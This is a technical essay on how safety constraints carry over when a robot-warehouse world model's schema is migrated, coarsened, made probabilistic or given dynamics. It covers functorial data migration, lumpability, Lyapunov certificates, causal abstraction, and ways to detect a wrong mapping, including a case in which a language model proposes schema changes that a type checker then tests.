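A *view* is a table that a query computes from other tables. If the new schema consists of views of the old one, we can ask more directly which constraints must hold on every possible output, given the constraints on the old data. Klug and Price studied this question in the early 1980s for *functional dependencies*. A functional dependency X → Y requires any two rows that agree in column X to also agree in column Y.

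The warehouse rule can take this form if a single table, Presence, holds both robots and people, with columns for the occupant, its kind (robot or person), its cell and its zone. The dependency cell → kind means that all occupants of a cell are of the same kind, so no robot shares a cell with a person. Likewise, zone → kind forbids a robot and a person from sharing a zone. The dependency cell → zone holds because each cell is in one zone.

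To find out whether a dependency carries over, take two arbitrary output rows that agree on its left side, trace them back to old rows, and apply the old dependencies:

- Suppose the old rule is zone → kind, and the view drops the zone column. Two output rows with the same cell come from old rows with the same cell, and therefore the same zone, and therefore the same kind. The rule cell → kind holds in the view.
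- Suppose the old rule is cell → kind, and the view drops the cell column. Two output rows with the same zone may come from different cells, and nothing forces their kinds to agree. The rule zone → kind may fail, and the two rows are a counterexample.

The procedure stops because dependencies only equate values and never create rows. It works for views built with select, project, product and union. For a union, it also has to compare rows from different branches.

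Those comparisons matter when tables merge. Suppose two sites each satisfy cell → kind, and both have a cell called c1, which holds a robot at one site and a person at the other. If the manager pools the tables, c1 appears to hold both, so the pooled table breaks the rule even though neither site did. Adding a site column and changing the rule to "site and cell → kind" fixes this. If only site 1 had the original rule, the pooled table satisfies a *conditional* dependency, cell → kind for rows whose site is 1.

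In *Propagating Functional Dependencies with Conditions*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2008) study which conditional dependencies hold on a view. This problem ranges from solvable in polynomial time to undecidable, depending on the operations in the view and the kind of dependency. They also give new complexity bounds for ordinary functional dependencies when some columns have finitely many possible values.

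Columns with finitely many possible values make the check harder because they allow arguments by cases. If robots with the warning light on have a speed limit of 1.0, and so do robots with the light off, then all robots do. This follows only because the light has no third state. With many such columns, a program may have to try every combination of values.

The problem becomes undecidable if views can also use set difference, which keeps the rows of one table that are not in another. A view can then include any first-order query q. Suppose the old data have no constraints, q uses only tables other than Presence, and the view returns the Presence table if q returns at least one row and returns nothing otherwise. The rule cell → kind then holds on every output exactly when q returns no rows on any database, and no program can decide that for every q.

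### Composing and undoing mappings

Relational rules also cause problems when a schema changes twice. Suppose the first version of a schema records which loads each robot has carried. The second version keeps this record and gives each robot a badge. The third has only a table Log, which must contain (b, l) whenever a robot with badge b has carried load l.

The combined mapping from the first version to the third requires that, for each robot, some badge has *all* of that robot's loads in the log. No finite list of rules like those above expresses this. Suppose there were such a list, and its longest condition mentioned k rows. Take a robot with k + 1 loads, and a log in which every k of these loads share a badge but no badge has all k + 1. Each rule involves at most k of the loads, and some badge fits those, so the log satisfies the whole list, even though the two-step migration would have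 put all k + 1 loads under one badge.

If a safety rule forbids one badge from having all these loads, the violation is certain after two steps, but it doesn't appear in the list. Database theorists have solved this problem with *second-order* rules, which can mention an unknown function, in this case from robots to badges. In a functorial schema, the badge would be a column of Robot, and a column is already a function. The composite of two functors is also a functor, so composing them requires no new kind of rule.

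Undoing a mapping is difficult in both theories. Suppose the camera had seen a robot only at c2. The solutions would be the same as before, because the sensor reading already requires a robot at c3. Nobody can tell from the new database whether the camera confirmed that reading, so an old rule that every sensor reading needs a camera sighting can't be checked after the migration.

### Hundreds of schema versions

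The PRISM system applies some of this theory to running databases. An engineer describes a schema change as a sequence of operators, such as one that decomposes a table into two. PRISM then migrates the data and rewrites old queries so that existing applications keep working. *Update Rewriting and Integrity Constraint Maintenance in a Schema Evolution Support System* (Curino, Moon and colleagues, 2011) presents its successor, PRISM++, which adds operators that change constraints and also rewrites updates. The paper describes both tasks as significantly harder than migrating data and rewriting queries.

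Suppose the manager decomposes Robot into one table of positions and another of speed limits, each with a column for the robot's identifier. PRISM++ automatically declares the identifier a key in each table and adds a foreign key in each direction, so every row in one table matches exactly one row in the other. Spivak's split of an employee table needed the same links to avoid losing information.

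When an operator has several possible inverses, an engineer still has to choose one at the time of the schema change, with guidance from the system. Updates from old applications can fail if the new constraints are stricter. This is the right behaviour for a safety rule, because otherwise an old application could write a forbidden state.

Curino and colleagues tested PRISM++ on real schema histories, including those of the genetics database Ensembl, which had more than 410 versions in nine years, and Wikipedia, which had more than 240 in six. Both averaged a new version roughly every eight or nine days. The developers later extended the collection to 15 histories with almost 2,000 schema changes. If world models change as often, nobody could review every safety rule by hand, so some automation would be necessary.

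This is better evidence of practical use than CQL's chemistry project and recreated manufacturing scenario. But it concerns keys, foreign keys and simple conditions on column values in information systems. Keys and foreign keys can express the warehouse rule if the manager adds a table that assigns one kind of occupant to each cell and requires every row of Presence to match it. As in CQL, an engineer would have to think of this encoding.

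### Choosing between the two

Functors work better for a long version history because they compose without a richer rule language, but the relational approach is more flexible for a single change. A relational rule can relate any pattern in the old schema to any pattern in the new one and leave values unspecified, whereas a functor must send each table to one table and each column to one path. Relational theory also covers inequalities more fully, and the constraint "no two robots in a cell" requires them.

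The manager could combine the two by storing each schema change as a functor and using the view check to test whether the old constraints still imply each safety rule that forbids a pattern.

Relational data exchange also requires the manager to choose between an open and a closed world, a choice that the three functors leave implicit. If the manager migrates the data with Σ and finds no robot at c4, the manager can report the cell as clear only by assuming a closed world. That assumption is right only if the camera and the sensor together would have detected every robot.

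## What breaks when the world model has time, probability or continuous quantities?

Every safety rule so far has been about the warehouse at a single moment. A world model also has to predict what happens next and how likely it is, often using quantities such as speed and temperature. Schemas and functors can represent some of this, but fewer of the guarantees for safety rules hold.

### One state follows another

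Suppose a schema has one table, State, and one column, next: State → State. Each row is a state of the whole warehouse, whereas before, each instance was one state. An instance now consists of all the states and a function that takes each state to its successor, so the dynamics are deterministic.

Suppose a robot patrols a loop of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, moving one cell per step, and the manager wants to merge two of the six states. The merge is a colimit, so it merges those two rows and any others needed to keep "next" a function. A merged row can have only one successor, so the successors of the two old rows must also merge, then their successors, and so on.

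| States the manager merges | States that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5} |
| 0 and 2 | {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} |
| 0 and 1 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |

Merging two neighbouring cells therefore erases the whole patrol. The merged model is still accurate, because the map h from old states to merged ones satisfies h(next(x)) = next(h(x)). By induction, applying h to the original run gives the merged run at every step. If the merged run never enters a state that contains a hazard, the original never reaches a hazard. The original is in a goal state whenever the merged run is in a state that consists entirely of goal states.

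The column "next" also changes what row labels mean. A subinstance must contain every row that its columns point to, so here it must contain the successor of each of its states. Control engineers call such a set an *invariant*, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside. The largest subinstance without a hazard contains exactly the states from which the system never reaches a hazard.

If the old schema has no dynamics, Σ and Π can't supply any information about how the robot moves. Suppose the old schema has only a State table and the new one adds "next". Σ gives every old state an endless chain of placeholder successors, and Π returns all infinite sequences of old states, as it did with Alice and Bob.

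### Several possible next states

The manager can merge two neighbouring cells without losing the patrol by replacing the column "next" with a table Step whose two columns, from and to, each point to State. A state can now have any number of outgoing steps, so merging two states no longer forces their successors to merge. After cells 0 and 1 are merged, the model is *nondeterministic*, because the merged state has one step to itself and one to cell 2.

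The map from old states to merged ones is now a *simulation*. A simulation is a relation between the states of two models such that if s is related to t, and s can step to s′, then t can step to some t′ related to s′. Abadi and Lamport's refinement mappings are simulations that are also functions.

If the merged model simulates the original and can't reach any merged state that contains a hazard, the original can't reach a hazard. This is because any run of the original that reached a hazard would be matched step by step by a run of the merged model, which would end in a merged state containing that hazard.

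"Eventually reach the goal" does not carry back in this way. Suppose a robot with a low battery leaves its dock for the charger. It can step from the dock to c1, and from c2 it could step to the charger, but a wall between c1 and c2 leaves it stuck at c1. If the manager replaces c1 and c2 with the zone z1, the merged model has a step from the dock to z1 and another from z1 to the charger. The merged model's only run from the dock ends at the charger, which the real robot never reaches.

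The false guarantee depends partly on the robot halting. If the original model includes a step from c1 to itself, for waiting, the merged model has a step from z1 to itself and no longer guarantees arrival. In general, "every endless run reaches the goal" carries back to the original model if that model never halts, because the merged model matches each of the original's runs. "Some run reaches the goal" still doesn't carry back, since the merged model can join two steps that never follow each other in the original. Ruling this out requires a *bisimulation*, in which every step from a merged state is also available from each of the old states it combines.

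### Certifying a coarse model

*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) gives a general framework for dynamics of this kind. Like CatColab, the framework is based on double categories. One kind of arrow wires systems together, and the other maps one system to another, for example by a simulation or a coarse-graining. If the maps between components are compatible with the wiring, they combine into a map between the whole systems. The manager could therefore merge cells into zones separately in the robot model and the alarm model, as long as the alarm never depends on the exact cell.

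One of their examples merges the susceptible and recovered people in an epidemic model, so that recovered people can catch the disease again. Suppose there are 30 susceptible, 10 infected and 40 recovered people, and the limit is 50 infections at once. The original model can never exceed 40. The merged model has 70 susceptible people and can reach 80 infections, so checking it gives a false alarm. If the merged model had stayed within the limit, the original would have too, because every infection or recovery in the original has a counterpart in the merged model.

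Libkind and Myers proved nothing about specifications and left certified systems to future work. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, supplied a theorem. (ARIA funded both projects.) It concerns *Moore machines*, which have a set of states, an update u that takes a state s and an action a to the next state, and a view v that takes each state to an observation. A certificate consists of a condition φ on states, an assumption α about actions and a guarantee γ about observations, such that

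- if φ(s) and α(a) hold, then φ(u(s, a)) holds
- if φ(s) holds, then γ(v(s)) holds

Suppose a person stays in z1, and the coarse model records only the robot's zone. Each action is an order to go to a zone, and the robot's lamp is green when it is in z2. Let φ be "the robot is in z2", α be "the order is to go to a zone other than z1", and γ be "the lamp is green". Both conditions hold, so the coarse model is certified.

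The theorem transfers the certificate to the detailed model with four cells. Let σ send each cell to its zone, and translate each order to go to a cell into an order to go to its zone. The pulled-back condition is "the robot is at c3 or c4", and the pulled-back assumption is "the order is not to go to c1 or c2". The proof is short:

1. Suppose a detailed state s satisfies the pulled-back condition and an order satisfies the pulled-back assumption.
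2. By the coarse certificate, the next coarse state satisfies φ.
3. Because σ respects the dynamics, this coarse state is σ of the next detailed state, which therefore satisfies the pulled-back condition.

Combined with the strict translation, this preserves the original rule over time. The strict translation turns "no robot shares a cell with a person" into "no robot shares a zone with a person". If the manager can certify the second rule on the coarse model, its pulled-back version implies the first rule on the detailed model. But φ must be an invariant, and the strict translation may not be one. If it isn't, the manager has to find a smaller invariant inside it that contains the starting state, and such an invariant may not exist.

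Capucci and Myers also prove that certified machines can be wired together if each machine's assumptions follow from the others' guarantees and from assumptions about the surroundings. For example, a planner might guarantee that it never orders a robot into an occupied zone. So far, the theorem covers only rules that each state must satisfy. Capucci and Myers plan to extend it to conditions on whole runs, such as reaching a charger.

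### A merged state has no single probability

Suppose the warehouse reaches a hazard with probability 0.1 per step from state A and 0.001 per step from state B. The specification allows at most 0.01.

A column can't represent these probabilities, because it maps each row to exactly one row. The manager could attach a number to each row of the table Step, but the migrations have no operation that adds such numbers. If a migration merges A and B, their steps remain separate rows, and the probabilities of the steps out of the merged state add up to 2. A path equation can't require a sum of 1 either, because it compares two results for a single row. The basic theory of functorial data migration therefore doesn't cover probabilistic dynamics.

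Let q be the probability that the system is in A, given that it is in the merged state. The probability of a hazard at the next step is then

0.1q + 0.001(1 − q)

This can be anything from 0.001 to 0.1, and it is within the limit only if q is at most 1/11. The merged model does not record q, so a sound rule has to assume the worst case, 0.1, which is ten times the limit. The rule therefore rejects the merged state even if the system is always in B. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models can keep both possibilities because they assign a set of distributions to each state and action, but the worst case is still 0.1.

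Estimating q from past data is risky because q can change. Suppose the system starts in A or B with equal probability and stays there until a hazard occurs. The longer it runs without a hazard, the more likely it is to be in B:

| Steps without a hazard | Probability of being in A | Probability of a hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0505 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.0268 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.0078 |
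| 50 | 0.005 | 0.0015 |

Someone who measured the risk on systems that had already run for 50 steps would find it well within the limit, but would underestimate the risk at the start by a factor of more than 30.

### When is a probabilistic merge exact?

A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The merged process in the table is not a Markov chain, because its risk also depends on how long it has been running.

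The standard condition for an exact merge, *lumpability*, comes from Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, which *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) still cites. Group the states into blocks, and write P(s, s′) for the probability of a step from s to s′. The chain is lumpable if, for any two blocks U and V, the sum

P(s, s′) over all s′ in V

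is the same for every s in U. This sum is then the probability of a step from U to V in the merged chain.

Suppose there are two kinds of hazard, a collision and a fire. From state C, their probabilities are 0.004 and 0.002, and from state D they are 0.001 and 0.005. If both hazards are in one block, C and D each lead to it with probability 0.006, so the manager can merge C and D. If a rule sets a separate limit for fires, the hazards need separate blocks, and merging C with D is no longer exact. States A and B fail the condition either way, because their probabilities, 0.1 and 0.001, differ.

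Under lumpability, an upper limit on the probability of a hazard carries over exactly, for any number of steps. Lumpability means that all states in a block have the same probability of being in each block after one step. By induction, the same is true after n steps. If the hazard block is given no way out, the probability of being in it after n steps is the probability of a hazard within n steps.

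*Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (Crane, Holroyd and Russell, 2026) calls this condition *strong lumping* and contrasts it with *weak lumping*, which only requires the merged process to be a Markov chain for some starting distribution. Suppose that after every safe step, the system is in A with probability 0.05 and in B with probability 0.95, regardless of where it was before. If it also starts with these probabilities, the risk is always 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595, which is within the limit. But if the system starts in A, the risk at the first step is 0.1. A rule that relies on weak lumping must therefore specify the starting distribution.

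Lumpability also determines when the theorem of Capucci and Myers applies to Markov processes. Their framework allows random updates if one chooses how to turn a condition on states into one on distributions, for example "φ holds with probability at least 0.99". A map between two such processes must take the next-state distribution of each detailed state to that of its merged state, which is strong lumping. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to A and B. Such a threshold also requires care when machines are wired together, because two independent machines that are each safe with probability 0.99 are both safe with probability only about 0.98.

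### Joining two branches

Crane and colleagues' main theorem bears on version histories that branch. Suppose two branches each refine the same coarse Markov chain, one by adding battery temperatures and the other by adding people's positions. The theorem guarantees a single Markov chain that contains both refinements and in which their coarse states always match. But there can be more than one such chain, and a safety rule may depend on which one the manager picks.

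In the simplest case, the coarse chain has only one state. One branch predicts that a battery is hot with probability ½ at each step, and the other predicts that a person is nearby with probability ½, each independently of the past. The probability of a hot battery next to a person is ¼ if the two events are independent, ½ if they always coincide, and 0 if they never do. Crane and colleagues' construction gives ¼ because it makes the refinements independent given the coarse history, although neither branch contains evidence for that assumption.

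### Markov categories and causal models

One can replace the category of sets and functions with a *Markov category* instead of forcing probabilities into columns. The arrows in a Markov category are processes that may be random, and the category has operations for copying and discarding information. An arrow is deterministic if copying its output has the same effect as copying its input and running the process on each copy. A coin toss fails this test because two separate tosses may differ, while copies of a single result always match.

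*Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) uses Markov categories to add random trajectories to this kind of theory. A trajectory includes the joint distribution over successive states. This matters because safety rules often concern several moments at once, and the probabilities at each separate moment are not enough to evaluate them. Suppose a robot is in a hazardous state with probability 0.01 at each of 100 moments. If the same 1% of runs are hazardous throughout, the probability of ever seeing a hazard is 0.01. If each run is hazardous at exactly one moment, the probability is 1.

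Wang keeps the updates deterministic and explicitly names each source of randomness, because fully random updates would create hidden correlations that are hard to track. The main theorem is that a theory with these systems and trajectories exists. It does not cover specifications, and the theory still allows some trajectories whose distributions at different times are inconsistent with each other.

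Research on causal models comes closer to a preservation theorem. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines a causal model as a functor from a category built from a causal graph to a Markov category. Such a functor resembles an instance, with random processes in place of columns. An abstraction is a natural transformation with deterministic components, much like a homomorphism.

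Englberger and Dhami prove that their definition is equivalent to agreement about *interventions*, in which somebody sets a variable directly. Suppose setting a robot's speed to "slow" or "medium" gives a 0.001 probability of collision, and setting it to "fast" gives 0.1. The manager may merge "slow" with "medium", but not "medium" with "fast". As with lumpability, merged values must have the same effect on what follows. They also show that conclusions from *do-calculus*, the standard rules for reasoning about interventions, are valid for the original graph if they are valid for the merged one. Their merges can't delete a common cause of two variables, such as a shift schedule that affects both the number of people on the floor and the robots' speed.

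Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that this definition needs a fix and that the corrected version is a special case of their own. They choose a set of queries, such as the effect of a particular kind of intervention. An abstraction must give the same result whether one merges the inputs and runs the coarse query, or runs the detailed query and merges the outputs. So "setting the speed to slow leads to a collision with probability at most 0.01" carries over if the chosen queries include that intervention and the merge keeps collisions separate from other outcomes. Neither paper states a theorem about safety specifications or covers merges that are only approximately right.

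### Real numbers, units and thresholds

Equations work poorly for measured quantities. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3, so a schema that requires a robot's total load to equal the sum of two parts may reject correct data. Allowing a tolerance creates a different problem because Σ merges all values linked by a chain of equalities. If speeds within 0.5 of each other count as equal, then 0 equals 0.4, 0.4 equals 0.8, and 0.8 equals 1.2, so a stationary robot ends up with the same speed as one that is breaking the speed limit.

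To express an inequality, the manager could add a function "leq" to CQL's type side and write the limit as leq(speed, 1.0) = true. The prover could then use only the facts about "leq" that somebody had listed. Specialised solvers exist for inequalities over the real numbers, but Knuth–Bendix completion works with equations.

A mapping can confuse units without violating any equation. Suppose the old schema records speeds in kilometres per hour, with a limit of 3.6, and the new one records metres per second. A mapping that sends the old speed directly to the new one leaves the number 3.6 unchanged, because mappings do not alter the type side. The translated rule then allows 3.6 metres per second, which is almost 13 kilometres per hour. The correct mapping sends "speed" to 3.6 times the new speed, which gives a limit of 1.0 metre per second. If each unit had its own data type, CQL could reject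 the first mapping.

Probabilities have units too. A limit of 0.01 per step becomes about 0.005 if each step is half as long, assuming a constant risk.

Even with the right units, the threshold itself may have to change:

- A new sensor rounds speeds to the nearest tenth. A reading of 1.0 could mean 1.04, so the strict translation of "at most 1.0" accepts readings only up to 0.9.
- New robots brake half as hard. At 1.0 metre per second, the old robots stopped within 0.5 metres (at a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared), but the new ones need a full metre. To stop within 0.5 metres, they must stay below about 0.71 metres per second.

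In the second case, a schema mapping correctly carries over a limit that is no longer safe. The manager could avoid this by recording the limit along with the reason for it, which is the stopping distance.

### Differential equations

Engineers usually describe continuous change with *ordinary differential equations* (ODEs), which give each variable's rate of change. Functorial data migration treats each schema as a category, but according to Patterson's CatColab design note *Set-theoretic models of double theories* (February 2026), it doesn't help to treat an individual stock-flow diagram or system of ODEs that way.

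One reason is that arrows in a category must compose. Suppose the charging current appears in the equation for a battery's temperature, and the temperature appears in the equation for the fan speed. The current need not appear in the equation for the fan speed, so there is no natural composite arrow from the current to the fan speed.

Patterson's remedy is to let CatColab's theories omit the built-in identities that force the parts of a model to form categories. A model can then be just a set of variables and a set of contributions. Each contribution has a list of input variables and one output variable. It multiplies the inputs together and by a constant, then adds the result to the output's rate of change. In the basic version, the constants are not part of the model, so a safety limit that depends on them can't be a condition on the model alone. Each contribution also has its own constant,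 so nothing ensures that an infection removes as many susceptible people as it adds infected ones. A variant for stock-flow diagrams does ensure this, by subtracting from one stock what it adds to another.

Patterson expects that Σ and Δ can move such models between theories, and sketches how a graph could become a system of predator–prey equations. But nobody has studied this kind of migration theoretically, so no result shows which rules would still hold after it.

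Capucci and Myers do have a preservation theorem for one property of ODEs, stability. A stable system stays near an equilibrium under a small disturbance and returns to it once the disturbance ends. The certificate for stability is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero only at the equilibrium and shrinks when nothing disturbs the system.

Let x be a battery's temperature relative to the room, and let a be the heating from its charger, with the equation x′ = −x + a. The function x² is a certificate, because its rate of change satisfies

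2x(−x + a) ≤ −x² + a²

The right side minus the left side is (x − a)², which is never negative. Without heating, x² decreases at a rate of at least x². With heating, x² can grow only while it is less than a².

If a map from a detailed system to a coarse one respects the equations, a Lyapunov function for the coarse system pulls back to one for the detailed system, provided that only the detailed system's equilibrium maps to the coarse equilibrium. A change of units meets this condition, but a merge that drops a variable fails it because many states map to the coarse equilibrium. The condition is necessary because a battery's temperature can settle while its gas pressure, which the coarse model omits, keeps rising.

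## How could a wrong schema mapping be detected?

Every guarantee so far depends on a map that somebody supplies. Capucci and Myers, for instance, can transfer a certificate to a detailed model only after someone has decided which coarse state each detailed state belongs to. In functorial data migration, that map is the functor F. The theorems determine what follows from F, but they don't connect a table called Robot to actual robots.

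### A lawful mapping with the wrong meaning

Suppose the manager moves the warehouse database to a new system whose schema has the same four tables and three columns. The correct mapping sends each table to the one with the same name. The manager's mapping mistakenly swaps Robot with Person, along with their "at" columns. This mapping is still a functor, because each "at" column still runs from the right table to Cell and there are no path equations to violate.

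The swap translates the rule "no two robots share a cell" into "no two people share a cell". Two robots can then collide without breaking the rule, and two people who share a cell set off an alarm. The rule that no robot shares a cell with a person stays the same, because it treats robots and people alike, so testing only that rule would not reveal the error.

We can count the lawful mappings from the old schema to the new one. The column "in" can go to any arrow X → Y, and the two "at" columns can then each go to any arrow into X. For each table X, we multiply the number of arrows out of it by the square of the number of arrows into it (counting identities and two-step paths):

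3 × 1² + 3 × 1² + 2 × 3² + 1 × 4² = 40

The four terms are for Robot, Person, Cell and Zone. Only one of the 40 mappings is right, but CQL's equation check accepts them all because the old schema has no equations to translate.

### Symmetries of a schema

The swap is harder to detect than the other 38 mistakes because it is a *symmetry*, an invertible mapping from a schema to itself. Call a check *structural* if consistently renaming tables and columns never changes its verdict. No structural check can catch a symmetry:

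1. Let F be the right mapping and σ a symmetry of the old schema. The wrong mapping sends each table s to F(σ(s)), and it is lawful because both σ and F are.
2. Rename every old table s to σ(s), and the columns likewise. The schema looks exactly as before, because σ is a symmetry.
3. After the renaming, the wrong mapping is F. A structural check therefore gives F and the wrong mapping the same verdict.

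Adding a constraint can break the symmetry. Suppose robots and people both have a column "assigned" that points to a zone, but only robots have to stay in their assigned zone. The schema then contains the equation "at, then in = assigned" for robots alone. Swapping robots and people turns this into the same equation for people. The new schema does not imply that equation, so CQL rejects the swap.

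But CQL would still accept a variant of the swap that sends the robots' "assigned" to the people's path "at, then in", which again makes the translated equation trivial. This variant has no inverse, so a manager who knows that the change only renames things can rule it out by requiring one.

Attributes can also help detect a wrong mapping. If robots have a numerical speed limit and people have only a name, Person has no numerical column for the speed limit to map to. But CQL would accept a constant such as 0 instead, and if the schema also records people's heights as numbers, the speed limit could map to height.

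### On what basis does one choose a mapping?

Durusau (2014), in *Metaphor*, raised this problem after finding a web tool for functorial data migration. If one schema contains only firstName and another only givenName, mapping one to the other is easy, but Durusau asked, "On what basis did I make such a mapping?" People cannot be sure that their mappings agree unless they know which properties of the two subjects had to match.

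Durusau is right that the method gives no basis for deciding which elements correspond. With one element on each side, mapping firstName to shoeSize would satisfy the formal rules just as well as mapping it to givenName. But an ordinary migration script that copies firstName into givenName relies on the same judgement, which is often hard to find in the code. A schema mapping states the judgement in a few lines that a second person can read and dispute, and software can work out its consequences before any data move.

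One can also make the meanings part of the schema. *Ologs* are categories in which every table and column has a description in ordinary language. *Toward formalizing ologs* (2015) requires a mapping to respect these descriptions as well as the arrows, and gives an example in which the obvious identity functor does not meet this requirement. The requirement would expose the swap if the labels read "a robot" and "a person", but someone still has to decide whether two differently worded labels mean the same thing.

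### Round trips

The unit I → ΔΣI compares the original data with what comes back after a round trip. Suppose the manager's mapping sends both Robot and Person to Robot. Σ puts r1, r2 and p1 into the new Robot table, and Δ copies all three into both old tables, so 12 rows come back instead of 9. The counit ΔΠI → I also reveals the mistake. Π creates a row for each pair of a robot and a person in the same cell, but there are no such pairs, so both tables come back empty.

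With the original warehouse data, exactly two of the 40 lawful mappings, the right one and the swap, return the same 9 rows after Σ and Δ.

The swap passes, as every symmetry does, because it is *fully faithful*, meaning that each arrow g: F(s′) → F(s) comes from exactly one old arrow m: s′ → s. Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, note that the unit is an isomorphism whenever F is fully faithful. This is because Σ glues every row that g would add to an existing row of s, and never glues two rows of s together.

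Round trips also flag correct mappings. When the manager deliberately merged Cell and Zone into Place, only 7 rows came back. The test shows where a mapping loses or adds something, and the manager has to decide whether that was intended.

### States with known verdicts

A more direct test applies the translated rule to states whose correct verdict somebody already knows. Two states expose the swap:

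- Two robots are at c3. The state is unsafe, but the swapped rule accepts it.
- Two people are at c2 and the robots are apart. The state is safe, but the swapped rule rejects it.

To test a mapping, someone has to look at the actual floor and record its state separately in each schema, without using the mapping. A tester might instead take a new state J, compute ΔJ with the suspect mapping, and check that the old rule on ΔJ agrees with the translated rule on J. The satisfaction condition guarantees that they agree, however wrong the mapping is.

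Such a double record also allows a test that needs no safety rule. Wang and Buehler count a schema change as verified only if, among other things, there is a homomorphism I → ΔJ that sends each old row to its counterpart in the new data and never sends two rows to the same one. Under the swap, r1 and r2 would both have to go to p1, the only person, so no such map exists. If there were as many people as robots, a map might exist by accident. Serial numbers prevent this, because a homomorphism leaves data values unchanged and no person has r1's serial number.

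Two test states are enough if the old rule and its translation each forbid a single pattern without inequalities, such as an arm and a person in the same cell.

- *The smallest state that contains the hazard* has one arm, one person, one cell, one zone and no carts. If the translated rule rejects this state, it rejects every state with the hazard, because homomorphisms take matches to matches. A rule that mentions carts by mistake accepts it and fails the test.
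- *The smallest state that the translated rule forbids* tests for false alarms. If it contains the hazard, so does every state that the rule rejects. A rule that forbids an arm and a person in the same *zone* fails here, because its smallest forbidden state has them in different cells.

"No two robots share a cell" contains an inequality, so this shortcut does not cover it.

### Checking mappings with a reasoner

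Ontology researchers have stronger automatic checks than path equations. Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, tests *crosswalks*, which are lists of correspondences between the classes of two ontologies. They connect the Information Exchange Standard (IES), a common vocabulary for exchanging information across government, with 13 other ontologies for buildings, energy, sensors and similar subjects. A *reasoner*, a program that derives logical consequences, examines each merged ontology for two faults:

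- The merge forces a class to be empty that could have had members before.
- The merge implies a new subclass relation between two classes of the same original ontology.

Matching software proposed 90 correspondences. A reviewer then rejected some and added others. A separate certification step compared the class hierarchies and weakened claims that the hierarchies did not support, for example from "the same as" to "narrower than".

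| Crosswalks | New subclass relations | Newly empty classes |
|---|---|---|
| As proposed by the software | 526 | 97 |
| Certified only | 0 | 57 |
| Reviewed only | 73 | 89 |
| Reviewed and certified | 0 | 52 |

With both steps, 11 of the 12 pairs with shared classes passed. All 52 remaining empty classes came from one correspondence, which equated the IES class Asset with a class that the other ontology's own axioms force to be empty.

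Checking the ontologies in pairs missed one wrong match. A Floor is a structure that people walk on in the building extension of IES, but a level of a building in the building ontology Brick. The reviewer accepted the match, and the reasoner found no fault in the pair. In a third ontology, however, building elements and zones (such as storeys) have no members in common, so merging all the building ontologies made five Brick classes empty. After Rovai removed the match, the merged ontology passed and implied 290 links between the other building ontologies that nobody had written down.

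The same approach can work for a warehouse with a version history. If the schemas of two versions do not distinguish robots from people, the schema of a connected charging system might. A new mapping should therefore be checked against the constraints of every schema it connects to, directly or indirectly.

The reasoner can only find contradictions with axioms that somebody wrote. One certified crosswalk equates an IES event, which lasts for some time and has participants, with another ontology's event, which is an instantaneous boundary. Rovai considers this match wrong, but it passes because no axiom in either ontology forbids it.

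### The airline-ticket case

The research lab Ink & Switch published a case study from the CatColab project in which a language model proposes changes to a schema and a type checker tests them against the data. The data are a random sample of flight itineraries that the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes each quarter. The Coupon table has a row for each flight, Market has a row for each direction of a trip, and Ticket has a row for each itinerary. Each coupon points to its market and its ticket, and each market points to its ticket.

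The process starts with a loose schema and tightens it:

1. The language model writes a schema with the three links and treats every other column as text. The type checker reports any row whose link leads nowhere.
2. The user adds the equation that a coupon's ticket is its market's ticket. If the type checker confirms it, the direct column from Coupon to Ticket is redundant, and a formula can replace it.
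3. The language model suggests more constraints, for example that every ticket has at least one market. "Many, but not all" of its suggestions hold in the data.
4. Text columns become numbers or truth values where appropriate, and the type checker reports any entry that does not convert.

This division of labour is sensible because a false suggestion does little harm when a reliable program can test it. But the type checker tests only whether a constraint holds in the current data. For example, the original warehouse data satisfy "every zone contains a robot", though nobody intended that as a rule. An intended constraint may also fail because the data contain an error.

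In the last, more drastic change, the user asks the language model to move airport details that all three tables repeat, such as country and state, into a new table, Airport. Coupon and Market then each have two columns, Origin and Dest, that point to Airport, while Ticket has only Origin. Ink & Switch suggest inspecting the new schema as a first check.

Inspection can reveal a missing table or column, but not a swap of Origin and Dest in Market, because that swap is a symmetry of the schema as drawn. A better test is to rebuild the old tables with Δ and compare them with the originals. If the language model filled the new columns the wrong way round but wrote the mapping correctly, every trip in the rebuilt tables will be reversed. The test can't detect the error if the model made the same swap in both places, because the rebuilt tables will then match the originals.

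An additional constraint that a ticket's origin must be the origin of at least one of its markets would catch the double error. After the swap, the only market on a one-way ticket from Boston to Denver starts in Denver, which violates the constraint. A return ticket would still pass because its reversed homeward leg starts in Boston. The test therefore works only if the data include one-way trips.

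### When no mapping is adequate

Sometimes the right mapping is not on the list at all. Suppose the old schema records only the zone of each robot and person, and the new one records only ventilation areas that cut across the zones:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | z1 | z1 | z2 | z2 |
| Area | a1 | a2 | a2 | a3 |

A robot in z1 may be in a1 or a2, and a robot in a2 may be in z1 or z2. A functor that sends Zone to Area satisfies the functor laws, but it treats every area as a zone.

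A *span* avoids this by using a third schema R with mappings F: R → S and G: R → T to the old and new schemas. R contains only what the two have in common, perhaps the tables Robot and Person and a column that gives each robot's operator. Suppose an old state I and a new state J agree on this common part, so that pulling each back to R gives isomorphic instances. For any sentence φ about R, the satisfaction condition applies once to F and once to G:

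I satisfies F(φ) ⇔ the common part satisfies φ ⇔ J satisfies G(φ)

The rule "no person operates two robots" therefore carries over exactly. The remedy is only partial, because R cannot express a rule about zones. *Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2011) similarly lets people with different world-views communicate through what their ologs have in common.

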